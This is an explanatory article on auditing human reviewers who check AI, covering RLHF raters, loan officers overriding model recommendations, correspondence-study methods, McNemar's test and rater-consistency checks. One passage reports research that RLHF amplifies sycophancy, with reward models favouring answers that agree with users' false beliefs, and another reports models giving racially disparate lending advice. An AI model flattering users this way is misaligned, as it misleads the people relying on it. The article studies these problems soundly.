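# Using paired tests to audit the human reviewers who check AI

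## What do human reviewers of AI do, and how can their judgement fail?

Human reviewers of AI judge a system's outputs, either to help train the system or to check its work. Some compare a chatbot's answers and record which one they prefer, and developers use those records to adjust the chatbot. Others work in banks, recruiting departments or benefits offices, where they approve or reject a model's recommendations about people. Companies and regulators rely on both groups to catch the AI's mistakes, so it is worth measuring how well the reviewers judge.

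Paired tests are one way to measure failures in reviewers' judgement. They show reviewers two versions of a case that differ in one chosen feature, called the cue, and compare the judgements. Discrimination researchers have long tested employers and landlords this way, often through correspondence studies, in which fictitious applicants differ only in a signal of group membership such as a name. If decisions across many pairs change with a cue that should be irrelevant, the fault lies with the reviewers rather than the cases.

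### Rating answers for training

Reviewers who score or compare AI outputs are called raters. Most of them provide data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that uses people's comparisons in place of a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors watch pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and pick the better one. About an hour of such choices was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

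OpenAI later applied the method to written instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how about 40 contractors helped turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT:

1. Contractors write good answers to sample prompts, and developers train the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to one prompt and a rater ranks them. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. Each pair yields a preference label, a record of which of the two answers is better.
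3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on these labels. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, and training pushes the number up for preferred answers and down for the others.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scores well. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the version made in step 1.

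In the last step, the reward model replaces the raters, so any quirk in their labels can spread to prompts they never saw.

The link between labels and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

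Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. To fit the reward model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable.

The formula has no term for the rater. It assumes that each answer has one score, that all raters respond to that score, and that they depart from it only by chance, less often as the gap between two answers' scores widens. Christiano's team considered the last assumption unrealistic because people make mistakes at a fairly constant rate even when the choice is obvious, so they assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two deeper violations of these assumptions.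 People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. They also have different tastes, and the mixture of tastes behind a set of pairwise labels cannot be worked out from the labels alone. According to *PEBS* (2026), when developers pool everyone's ratings anyway, the reward model fits an average rater who matches no individual. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people".

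Raters also judge finished models by comparing one model's answers with another's. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to use the same workforce for training and for judging, because a good result shows that the model satisfies those raters, but not whether they reward the right things. OpenAI tested InstructGPT with raters who had produced none of its training data, and they liked it about as much as the original raters did. But the new raters came from the same vendors, so the test could have missed a bias common to that workforce.

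### Approving or overriding a recommendation

The other job starts once a system is in use. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from HIIG, a Berlin research institute for internet and society, describes how banks do this work. When a couple on parental leave applies for a mortgage, for example, a front-desk employee enters their income and debts. An outside credit bureau supplies a score, which the bank's own system turns into a traffic light. Green means approval and red means rejection, and the front desk has no authority to change either.

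If the result is yellow, the file goes to a risk analyst. The couple's income has dropped temporarily, and they may own property that could secure the loan. The analyst weighs this and decides. An adviser told the institute about a similar case, in which a colleague found the drop in income understandable and had the application processed by hand.

American bank examiners call approving an applicant below the score cut-off a low-side override, and rejecting one above it a high-side override. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, tells examiners in the *Fair Lending* chapter of its examination manual to check whether the reasons that excused one group's low scores would also have excused another's. In *Implementing a Fair Lending Action Plan to Manage Discretion in Credit Decisions*, the FDIC suggests that banks consider having someone more senior approve every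 exception, and that they keep the reasons on file.

The systems widely used at banks still run mostly on fixed if-then rules, HIIG notes, but some lenders give a model a much larger role. *The value of Man in AI and Man* studies a small-business lender whose AI recommends whether to approve a loan, along with the amount, interest rate and term. Loan officers then make the final decision on all of these and may reverse a rejection. The lender had let the AI decide alone from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought the officers back, partly to reach clients for whom the standard data provide little information. *Second Opinions* offers some evidence that human reviewers add useful information. It uses data from LendingClub, a lender that randomly selected some borrowers for human verification. Among borrowers with identical credit profiles on paper, the reviewers' changes to interest rates predicted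 later default beyond what the AI had predicted.

Recommendations can concern actions as well as people. A software agent may propose a payment or a database change and wait for someone to approve it. That reviewer is in much the same position as the analyst.

### Inconsistency, bias and deference

Reviewers in either job can fail in three ways, which call for different tests.

Reviewers are inconsistent when they give different answers to the same case. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a rater in a public dataset who had given the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and the chatbot's greeting in return, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale.

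A reviewer's judgement is biased when an irrelevant cue changes it. In research on US mortgages published by the World Bank, minority applicants were 1.6% less likely to be rejected when a minority loan officer handled the file than when a white officer did. Researchers can use lending records like these to tell that the pairing of officer and applicant matters, but they can't easily tell which officer applied the right standard.

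Deference means following the AI's recommendation without enough independent checking. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a hypothetical lender who is told that an applicant is high risk but that the model is unsure, and who rejects the applicant without examining the file. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) calls this rubber-stamping, and points out that under EU law a decision that relies heavily on an automated score can count as automated even when a person is involved. In a field experiment described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers decided more accurately and more fairly when researchers encouraged them to question the AI's advice than when the officers accepted it automatically.

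A reviewer can have one of these faults without the others. Someone who marks down every applicant with a foreign name is biased but consistent, while someone who decides by tossing a coin is inconsistent but favours no group. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation is as consistent as the model and passes on all its biases. A reviewer who is willing to overrule the model may still have poor judgement. *Unequal Uncertainty* also describes a lender who refuses an applicant the model would have approved. If such refusals fall mainly on a protected group, its members would have done better with the model alone.

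### What averaging removes and what it leaves

The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to hire more of them, which reduces the effect of independent random errors. If three raters each pick the better answer 72% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 81% of the time. In practice, the gain tends to be smaller. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a study of AI-written summaries, taking the majority of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Some of the shortfall may come from mistakes the raters shared, and some from disagreement among the researchers.

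A mistake that raters share survives any amount of averaging. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give the arithmetic. Let p be the share of raters who would prefer answer A in the absence of bias, f the fraction of labels given under distorting conditions, and δ the amount by which those conditions raise the chance of choosing A. The share that developers observe is

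p + f × δ

Suppose two answers are equally good, so p is 0.50. If a fifth of the labels come from raters whom stressful work has made 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting answer, the observed share will be 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53. Collecting a million more labels in the same way would make the estimate more precise, but it would stay near 0.53 instead of returning to 0.50.

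Shared conditions also reduce how much new information each additional rater adds, because raters who work for the same vendor on the same material tend to make similar errors. With groups of 200 raters and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the average less certain than the headcount suggests, though it does not itself shift the average. The arithmetic holds for any shared bias, but these figures are illustrative. Nobody has yet measured how strongly the errors of RLHF raters correlate, or whether stress shifts their preferences in the way the two researchers suspect.

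The reward model then learns to score the bias as if it were quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 53% preference becomes a score gap of about 0.12. Tuning can magnify that gap, because in the ideal case it multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.3. Two answers that the model would otherwise give equally often then appear in a ratio of roughly 77 to 23.

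Something similar seems to happen with sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user who is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that if raters prefer, on average, answers that agree with the user over answers that correct them, a reward model that fits those preferences will have the same bias, and even mild tuning with it will make the language model more sycophantic. They also tested public reward models on questions in which the user states a false belief, using 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question. The agreeing answers earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy became more common on those questions and rarer on the rest.

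The experiment tested reward models, not raters, so it does not show where the lean came from. A reward model that cannot recognise a correct answer might favour the wrong one even if the labels it was trained on were unbiased.

### What human ratings are still for

In 2026 people no longer supply all the feedback, and much of what is left to them is work that no program can check. Developers don't need a rater when a program can check the result, such as a mathematical answer, a piece of code or whether every sentence starts with the letter g. AI models also produce preference labels in place of people. The balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert writes that professional workforces still generate data for the most popular models, and that much of the other human effort goes into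 writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of what models can do. Ghafouri and colleagues add that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

Human reviewers are hard to check because measuring their accuracy requires a reference answer, a judgement that the scorer treats as correct, and often there is none. The preferred answer in a pair is only better than the alternative, as Lambert points out, and both may be wrong. Experts do not reliably supply a reference answer either. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons. Agreement reached about 95% where they had talked the comparisons over, but that is a slow way to check reviewers' work.

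Züger and colleagues define a good loan decision as one that is at least profitable, unlikely to end in default and lawful, with fairness to the applicant as a possible further standard. These aims can conflict. Repayment also takes years to observe, and a rejected applicant never gets the chance to repay that loan. A paired test doesn't require knowing whether the applicant deserved the loan, because the same application should get the same decision under two different names.

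## How do paired tests detect discrimination, and when do they mislead?

The earliest paired tests used people rather than paper files. In an in-person audit, researchers recruit two testers who differ in race or another protected trait, give them equivalent qualifications and have both seek the same job or home. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has released four national housing studies of this kind, in 1977, 1989, 2000 and 2012. HUD reported that agents in the 2012 study rarely refused minority homeseekers an appointment to see an advertised home, but that less blatant unequal treatment persisted.

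### From matched testers to matched résumés

Heckman's *Detecting Discrimination* (1998) brings together three American hiring audits in which white and Black testers applied for the same jobs:

| City | Audits | Both got the job | Neither did | Only the white tester | Only the Black tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 197 | 22 | 147 | 19 | 9 |
| Washington | 241 | 40 | 141 | 46 | 14 |
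| Denver | 145 | 23 | 103 | 7 | 12 |

When an employer hires neither tester, the decision doesn't show which one the employer would have preferred. Employers treated both testers alike in about 86% of the Chicago and Denver audits, mostly by hiring neither. Heckman wrote that "only a zealot can see evidence in these data of pervasive discrimination", but when Washington employers hired only one tester, they chose the white tester more than three times as often as the Black one.

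The Denver results go the other way because of one pair of testers. In that pair's 53 audits, the Black tester alone got the job ten times and the white tester alone never did. In the other four pairs combined, the white tester alone got the job seven times and the Black tester alone twice. The Black tester in the unusual pair may have interviewed better. Researchers match testers on height, weight, age, dialect and dress, and coach them for several days, but two people still differ in many ways. Audits are expensive, so a study can afford only a few pairs, and one bad match can change its result.

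The testers also know what the study is about. Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012), reports that trainers in well-known American audits told testers about "the pervasive problem of discrimination". Testers who expect to be treated badly may behave in ways that lead to worse treatment.

Correspondence studies avoid these problems by sending written applications from fictitious people. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, started from real résumés on job sites. They removed the owners' names and replaced Boston schools and employers with Chicago ones, and vice versa. They used Massachusetts birth records to choose new first names that were much more common among white babies than Black babies, or the reverse.

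They then answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs, usually sending four résumés to each, two stronger and two weaker. Within each quality level, they randomly gave one résumé a name like Emily Walsh and the other a name like Lakisha Washington. Each applicant had a phone number that led to a voice mailbox, where the researchers counted callbacks.

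Of the 4,870 résumés sent, those with white names drew a callback 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%. The difference of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the benefit of eight more years of experience.

### What random assignment shows, and what it leaves open

In ordinary hiring records, white and Black applicants may differ in ways that employers can see but researchers can't. Randomly assigning names to the résumés avoided this problem. The same résumé sometimes carried a white name and sometimes a Black one, so better résumés weren't more likely to have white names. Apart from chance, only the names can explain the gap in callbacks.

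It is less clear what employers infer from the names. "Latoya" may suggest a poor family as well as a Black one, so an employer might be reacting to class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this using the education of mothers who gave their babies each name. Black babies called Kenya or Jamal tended to have better educated mothers than those called Latonya or Leroy. If class drove the callbacks, names chosen by better educated mothers should have received more callbacks within each race and sex. They tended to receive slightly fewer in all four groups, although none of the correlations was statistically significant. That counts against the class explanation but doesn't rule it out, since there were only nine names in each group and an employer's impression of a name may not match the birth records.

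Nor does a gap in callbacks reveal the employer's motive. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, distinguishes two main explanations. In taste-based discrimination, an employer values two equally productive people differently because of their identity. In statistical discrimination, the employer cares only about productivity but treats identity as a clue to it, and the belief behind the clue may be wrong. Either employer would call Emily and ignore Lakisha. American law forbids both, according to Neumark and Rich (2016), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*

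The right fix depends on the reviewer's motive. A fuller file should help a reviewer who is guessing about what the file leaves out, but not one who dislikes the group. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, stronger résumés raised the callback rate for white names from 8.5% to 10.8%, but for Black names only from 6.2% to 6.7%. The researchers thought that neither guessing nor dislike explained this pattern well. They suggested that busy employers might stop reading when they reach a Black name, in which case adding information further down the page would do little good.

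### Counting split pairs

Suppose a bank tests its loan reviewers with 200 pairs of applications. Version A has a white-sounding name, version B has a Black-sounding name, and the reviewers decide as follows:

| | Approve version B | Reject version B |
|---|---|---|
| **Approve version A** | 120 | 22 |
| **Reject version A** | 8 | 50 |

The reviewers approve version A 142 times (71%) and version B 128 times (64%), a gap of 7 percentage points. Both versions receive the same decision in 170 of the 200 pairs, so the gap comes entirely from the other 30, the split pairs. The reviewers approve only A in 22 split pairs and only B in 8, which gives (22 − 8) / 200 = 0.07.

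McNemar's test, the standard test for such a table, also uses only the split pairs. If the name made no difference, each split pair would be as likely to favour one version as the other, like a coin toss. With b pairs favouring A and c favouring B, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (22 − 8)² / (22 + 8) = 196 / 30 = 6.53

If the name had no effect, a statistic at least this large would occur about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01). An exact calculation with 30 coin tosses gives 1.6%. This is fairly good evidence of some bias, but the size of the bias is uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 12 points.

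The table doesn't show which of the 22 decisions the name changed. Erratic reviewers also decide the two versions of a pair differently, but they favour each version about equally often. The eight pairs in which version B did better may come from such errors, or from a few reviewers who tend to favour version B. If many reviewers took part, the 7-point gap describes the group and is weak evidence about any one reviewer.

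The same test gives 17.1 for the Washington audits, which chance would almost never produce. Chicago's 3.6 is borderline (p ≈ 0.06), and Denver's 1.3 could easily be due to chance. These three results need some caution because the test treats every pair of decisions as independent, but the same few testers went to dozens of employers. In their own study, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that 111 employers favoured white names and 46 favoured Black names, which gives a statistic of about 27.

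### How a reviewer with one standard can look biased

A correspondence study can mislead even when its pairs match perfectly. In 1993 Heckman and Peter Siegelman showed that a reviewer who holds two groups to the same standard may still approve them at different rates because of characteristics the file leaves out.

A hypothetical reviewer approves an applicant when the quality visible in the file, plus some unseen factors, exceeds a threshold. The unseen factors, which might include how carefully the applicant manages money, average zero in both groups of applicants, but their standard deviation is 2 in one group and 1 in the other. Since the reviewer can't observe these factors, Neumark suggests thinking of the reviewer as guessing them, and the guesses vary more for the group with the larger standard deviation.

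If d is the distance of the visible quality above the threshold and σ is the group's standard deviation, the approval rate is Φ(d / σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It gives these rates for identical files:

| Visible quality | Narrow-spread group (σ = 1) | Wide-spread group (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| One unit below the threshold | 16% | 31% |
| At the threshold | 50% | 50% |
| One unit above the threshold | 84% | 69% |

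The same reviewer seems to favour the wide-spread group by 15 points when the files are weak and the narrow-spread group by 15 points when they are strong. A weak applicant needs unusually good unseen factors, which are more common in the group where those factors vary widely. A strong applicant only needs to avoid unusually bad ones, which are also more common in that group.

The same effect can hide real bias. Suppose the reviewer demands one extra unit of quality from the group with the wider spread. Its weak files are now two units short of approval. Because the group's standard deviation is 2, they are one standard deviation short, just like the other group's weak files. The reviewer approves 16% of both, so a test that used only weak files would find no bias.

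Most studies use applicants of roughly one level of quality, and researchers seldom know where that level falls among the applications an employer normally receives. Neumark points out that weak applicants get few callbacks, which leaves little to compare, while employers may pass over very strong ones as overqualified. HUD's 2012 study used testers who were plainly qualified for the homes they asked about. PRRAC, a civil rights research group, objected in its response, *New report demonstrates persistence of housing discrimination*, that the results therefore do not reflect what renters with more marginal qualifications face.

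Even if the critique is right, the name on the file still changed the decision, and Bertrand and Mullainathan argue that using race this way meets the legal definition of discrimination. But a gap in approvals may not show that the reviewer applies a stricter standard to one group, or that the gap would be the same with stronger or weaker files. Neumark and Rich prefer to remove the part of the gap that comes from unequal spread, which they regard as mostly a product of the quality level the researchers happened to choose. They accept that someone who also considers this part discriminatory might want to keep it. An auditor should probably report the gap both with and without it, since a rejected applicant may not care which mechanism caused the rejection.

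### Neumark's correction

Neumark found a way to separate the effect of different standards from the effect of unseen factors that vary more in one group than the other, provided that the study includes applicants of different quality. Qualifications affect approval less in the group whose unseen factors vary more. Researchers can therefore compare the strength of that effect across the groups to estimate how much the variation differs, and then use this to estimate any difference in standards.

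The calculation is short for the example above. Each approval rate corresponds to a distance from the threshold, in standard deviations:

1. For the narrow-spread group, rates of 16% and 84% correspond to −1 and +1. Two units of extra quality moved the group by two standard deviations.
2. For the wide-spread group, 31% and 69% correspond to −0.5 and +0.5. The same two units moved it by only one standard deviation, so its unseen factors must vary twice as much.
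3. Doubling the wide-spread group's distances puts them back into units of quality, at −1 and +1. They match the other group's, so the reviewer applies one standard to both.

The reviewer who demands an extra unit from the wide-spread group approves 16% of that group's weak files and 50% of its strong ones, which correspond to −1 and 0 standard deviations. The distance between them is again one standard deviation, so the spread is double the other group's. Doubling the values gives −2 and 0, which are one unit below the other group's at both levels. That gap is the hidden penalty. With real data, researchers estimate the penalty and the spread together in a heteroskedastic probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that lets the spread differ between groups.

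The method assumes that a qualification adds equally to perceived quality in both groups. It also assumes a threshold rule and normally distributed unseen factors. Researchers can partly check the first and main assumption if the study varies several qualifications. A difference between the groups in the spread of unseen factors should weaken the effects of experience, honours and language skills by the same proportion, so uneven ratios suggest that this assumption is wrong.

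Passing the check doesn't prove that a difference in spread explains the results, because an employer who discounts every credential on a Black applicant's résumé by the same proportion would also produce equal ratios. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, stronger résumés did little to help applicants with Black names. Employers may have been less certain about Black applicants, as in Neumark's model, or they may have skimmed those applicants' résumés. The correction attributes the pattern to a difference in spread either way.

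Neumark and Rich applied the correction to ten earlier studies that had the necessary variation in quality. Discrimination against ethnic minorities remained in all four housing studies, usually at about the same size. The six hiring studies had produced 14 estimates, all of which showed discrimination against a racial, ethnic or sexual minority. Only six of those estimates still showed discrimination after the correction.

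Not all of the other eight turned out to be false alarms. In a Belgian study, the apparent discrimination against Turkish applicants disappeared, and in a Malaysian one the estimate changed from favouring Chinese applicants to favouring Malays. But for Pakistani and Greek applicants in Canada, the corrected estimates were still large, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Some loss of precision is unavoidable because the correction estimates more quantities from the same data. In other cases, the correction increased the estimated discrimination against Chinese and Indian applicants in Canada and, slightly, against applicants with Black names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study.

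Neumark and Rich suggest that housing results hold up better because a landlord mainly wants to know whether the tenant can pay, and an enquiry can show that fairly completely, while an employer has to guess at much more. By the same reasoning, the problem might be milder for a reviewer who sees an applicant's verified income and debts than for one who reads résumés, though that would need testing.

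### Building a pair from a loan recommendation

The same design can test someone who reviews an AI's recommendations. Suppose a lender's model recommends approving a $30,000 loan to a café owner and estimates a 9% risk of default. The test designer makes two copies of the file, one with the name Emily Walsh and the other with the name Lakisha Washington. Both copies have the same income, debts, trading history and requested amount, as well as the same model recommendation, risk estimate and any reasons the model gives. If the recommendation changed along with the name, the designer could not tell whether a difference in decisions came from the reviewer's reaction to the name or from following the model.

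Several rules follow from the hiring and housing studies:

- Start with cases that could go either way, like the yellow files that banks send to risk analysts. If reviewers approve or reject nearly everything, few pairs will split. Then add somewhat stronger and weaker files, which show whether the gap depends on quality and make Neumark's correction possible.
- Change the cue everywhere it appears. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), altered names, titles and pronouns throughout each application, and took out details that could contradict them, such as a mention of a husband.
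- Check that people read the cue as intended. Bertrand and Mullainathan asked 30 members of the public about each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black names in the birth records but which many people did not perceive that way.
- Use several names for each group and many different files, so that one odd name or unusual business doesn't decide the result.
- Let chance decide which version a reviewer receives. If the designer adjusts the wording or layout to make two copies look less alike, chance should also decide which layout goes with which name.

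Each case a rater sees is a comparison of two AI answers, so a paired test needs two such comparisons. The first includes the cue in one answer, and the second omits the cue or moves it to the other answer.

### Should one reviewer see both versions?

Showing both versions of a file to the same reviewer reduces statistical noise. Some reviewers are stricter than others, but a reviewer's strictness affects both versions equally. In the 200-pair example, this kept the number of split pairs down to 30.

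Suppose instead that two different reviewers judge each pair and that their decisions on the same file are unrelated. With approval rates of 71% and 64%, about 51 pairs would favour version A and 37 would favour version B. The gap would still be 7 points, but McNemar's statistic would drop to about 2.2 (p ≈ 0.14), which is weak evidence. Real reviewers agree to some extent, so the evidence would weaken less in practice.

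If the same reviewer judges both versions, they may recognise the café and repeat their earlier decision to be consistent, or realise that the test is about names and behave carefully for the rest of it. Either reaction can hide bias. Unusual cues increase the risk of detection. *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies* reports an experiment in which researchers sent the same recipients more than one message from an uncommon minority group. Recipients detected the study, and the estimate of discrimination shrank. Three of the four housing studies that Neumark and Rich re-analysed avoided repetition by sending each landlord a single enquiry.

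Designers can make recognition less likely by showing reviewers the two versions weeks apart, with many ordinary files in between, and by avoiding memorable details. They can also ask reviewers afterwards whether anything looked familiar.

A reviewer who doesn't recognise that two versions are a pair may still decide the second differently because of the first, which is called carry-over. For example, someone who has just rejected Lakisha Washington may feel some pressure to approve the next Black applicant. Reviewers may also become stricter or more tired as a session goes on, which creates an order effect. If version A always came first and reviewers grew stricter, version A would look favoured even if the name had no effect.

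Showing version A first in half the pairs and version B first in the other half cancels a simple order effect, but not carry-over that depends on which name came first. To avoid this carry-over, the designer can compare only the first version of each file that each reviewer saw. This discards half the decisions, but reviewers made the remaining ones before seeing the other copy. If the gap between versions is much larger in these first decisions than in the full data, recognition or carry-over has probably hidden part of the gap in the full data.

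In a mirrored design, no reviewer sees the same file twice. One reviewer sees the café under Emily's name and a garage under a Black name, and a colleague sees the same two files with the names swapped. Across many files, each reviewer judges as many white names as Black ones, so a strict reviewer lowers the approval rates for both groups. This design suits an organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers are biased on average.

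A designer can test one particular reviewer without repeating any file by following Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent each employer different résumés and assigned the names at random. The reviewer sees many different loan files, each with a randomly assigned name. This is less precise than using identical copies, because differences between the files add noise and one person can judge only a limited number of test files.

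### Running the same pairs through the model

Researchers have also run correspondence experiments on language models. Gaebler and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. They asked eight language models to rate the candidates from 1 to 5. The models tended to rate women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. The pattern held when the researchers changed the instructions, and even when they substituted a mostly white school district. In the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), they suspect that developers slightly overcorrected when trying to remove bias after the initial training, but they did not test this.

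Other tasks gave the opposite result. In *What's in a Name?*, Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024) asked models including GPT-4 for advice in situations such as negotiating the price of a car. The advice disadvantaged names associated with women and racial minorities, and names associated with Black women did worst. Bowen and colleagues found that models recommended more rejections and higher interest rates for Black mortgage applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, according to Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*. The models in the hiring study date from 2023 and 2024 and have since been replaced by newer ones, so a lender can't assume that either result applies to its own system and has to test the model it uses on the decisions it makes.

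Models are easier to test than people in one respect, because a designer can start a fresh session for every file. The model then has no record of the other version, so recognition and carry-over do not arise.

A lender can use one set of pairs to test both the model and its reviewers. It first runs the two versions of each file through the model and records any difference in the recommendations. It then gives the files to reviewers with the same recommendation on both versions, which measures the reviewers' own response to the name. Finally, it can show another group of reviewers the model's actual recommendations and see whether their final decisions differ between versions more or less than the recommendations did.

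A small gap at every stage would show only that the model and the reviewers react little or not at all to the cues in the test. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the teaching applications, the differences between groups in the models' ratings hardly changed, and models could still infer both from what remained. A loan reviewer might likewise ignore the name Lakisha Washington but react to her address.

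## Does the same reviewer give the same answer twice?

Reviewers can contradict themselves even when no irrelevant cue influences them. To measure this, a tester has one person judge the same or an equivalent item on separate occasions. Repeat consistency is how closely those judgements match. Most of the recent evidence comes from raters, but the same checks would work on someone who reviews loan files.

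### Four checks on one rater

Ghafouri and colleagues, who found the rater that gave one greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100, describe four checks:

- Show the same item again later. They recommend at least 20 other items in between, so that the rater can't simply recall the first answer.
- Ask for the same judgement in new words. "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" should get the same rating.
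- Swap the order of two answers. A rater who prefers an answer on the left should still prefer it on the right.
- Show related items that should receive compatible ratings. Someone who finds a mild description of cruelty harmful shouldn't find a more graphic one harmless.

For the first three checks, the rater's score is the share of repeated items on which the two judgements match. Exact matches are rare on a 100-point slider, so the researchers suggest counting two scores as a match if they are within about 15 points of each other. A rater who chooses between two answers at random will match half the time, and one who places the slider at random will match about 28% of the time.

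Each check can catch a fault that another misses. A rater who always picks the left-hand answer looks perfectly consistent when shown the same pair again in the same layout, but fails whenever the two answers switch sides.

Ghafouri's team defined the order check but didn't run it. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study in which workers rated AI answers to job tasks, showed some workers the answers in a fixed order and others in a random order. The researchers compared the two groups to estimate how much position affected the ratings, then adjusted the fixed-order ratings. This corrects the group's average, but it doesn't identify which workers were influenced by position.

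### Repeating a choice after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests whether people repeat their choices. Participants compared two answers to their own ChatGPT questions, one written with access to stored personal information and one without. Three days later, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 51 times (68%).

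Participants preferred the same answer again 74% of the time (34 of 46) when they had first called it much better, and 59% of the time (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better. This fits the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts that people will be less consistent when two answers are close in quality. With so few comparisons, though, the difference could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 mismatches may have been ties rather than reversals.

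A rate of 68% can arise in very different ways. Suppose a rater leans towards one answer in every pair and picks it 80% of the time. The two choices will match with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Now suppose the rater has a firm view on 36% of the pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. The match rate is the same:

0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68

In the first case, every label carries some information, so averaging more labels will reveal the preference. In the second, most labels carry no information. Repeating each item once isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, but repeating it several times could be.

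### Looking for repeats in existing data

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for cases in which one person had rated similar things. For the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. Most of them talked with language models and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. For the second, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100.

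Ghafouri's team found similar items using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM, where 1 means identical. In PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice, they lowered the threshold to 0.7. They called a pair inconsistent if the rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of such differences.

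| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% |

Both rates are well below the roughly 72% that random slider positions would produce. They probably still overstate how often raters contradicted themselves, because texts with similar embeddings can differ in content. In PRISM, 70 of the 136 pairs dropped out when the researchers required identical answers as well as identical prompts, and raters may have had good reasons to score the answers in those 70 pairs differently.

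The problem is larger in PluriHarms. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater gave the more harmful prompt the higher score, which the study's later analysis counts as consistent.

The way Li and colleagues built the dataset may explain these near-matches. They had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, ranging from benign to unambiguously harmful, and kept at most two of the 11. So two prompts with similar embeddings may be versions of the same starting prompt that the model wrote to differ in harm.

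Ghafouri's team also reports that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. That figure deserves little weight because it is close to the 54.9% rate in a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, which the researchers used to check their results. The larger pool probably includes different models' answers to the same prompt, which a rater has good reason to score differently.

### Forty-four conflicting ratings

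The strictest comparison in PRISM requires the same rater, prompt, answer and model. This left 44 pairs, with scores that differed by 15 to 90 points and by 35 on average. The researchers sorted them into four categories:

| Category | What the rater is thought to be doing | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without having a view | 25 (57%) | A correct answer about burying a geocache: 89 and 15 |
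| Constructed preference | Forming a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | Misunderstanding the task or not reading the answer | 4 (9%) | An answer that only repeated the question: 47 and 1 |
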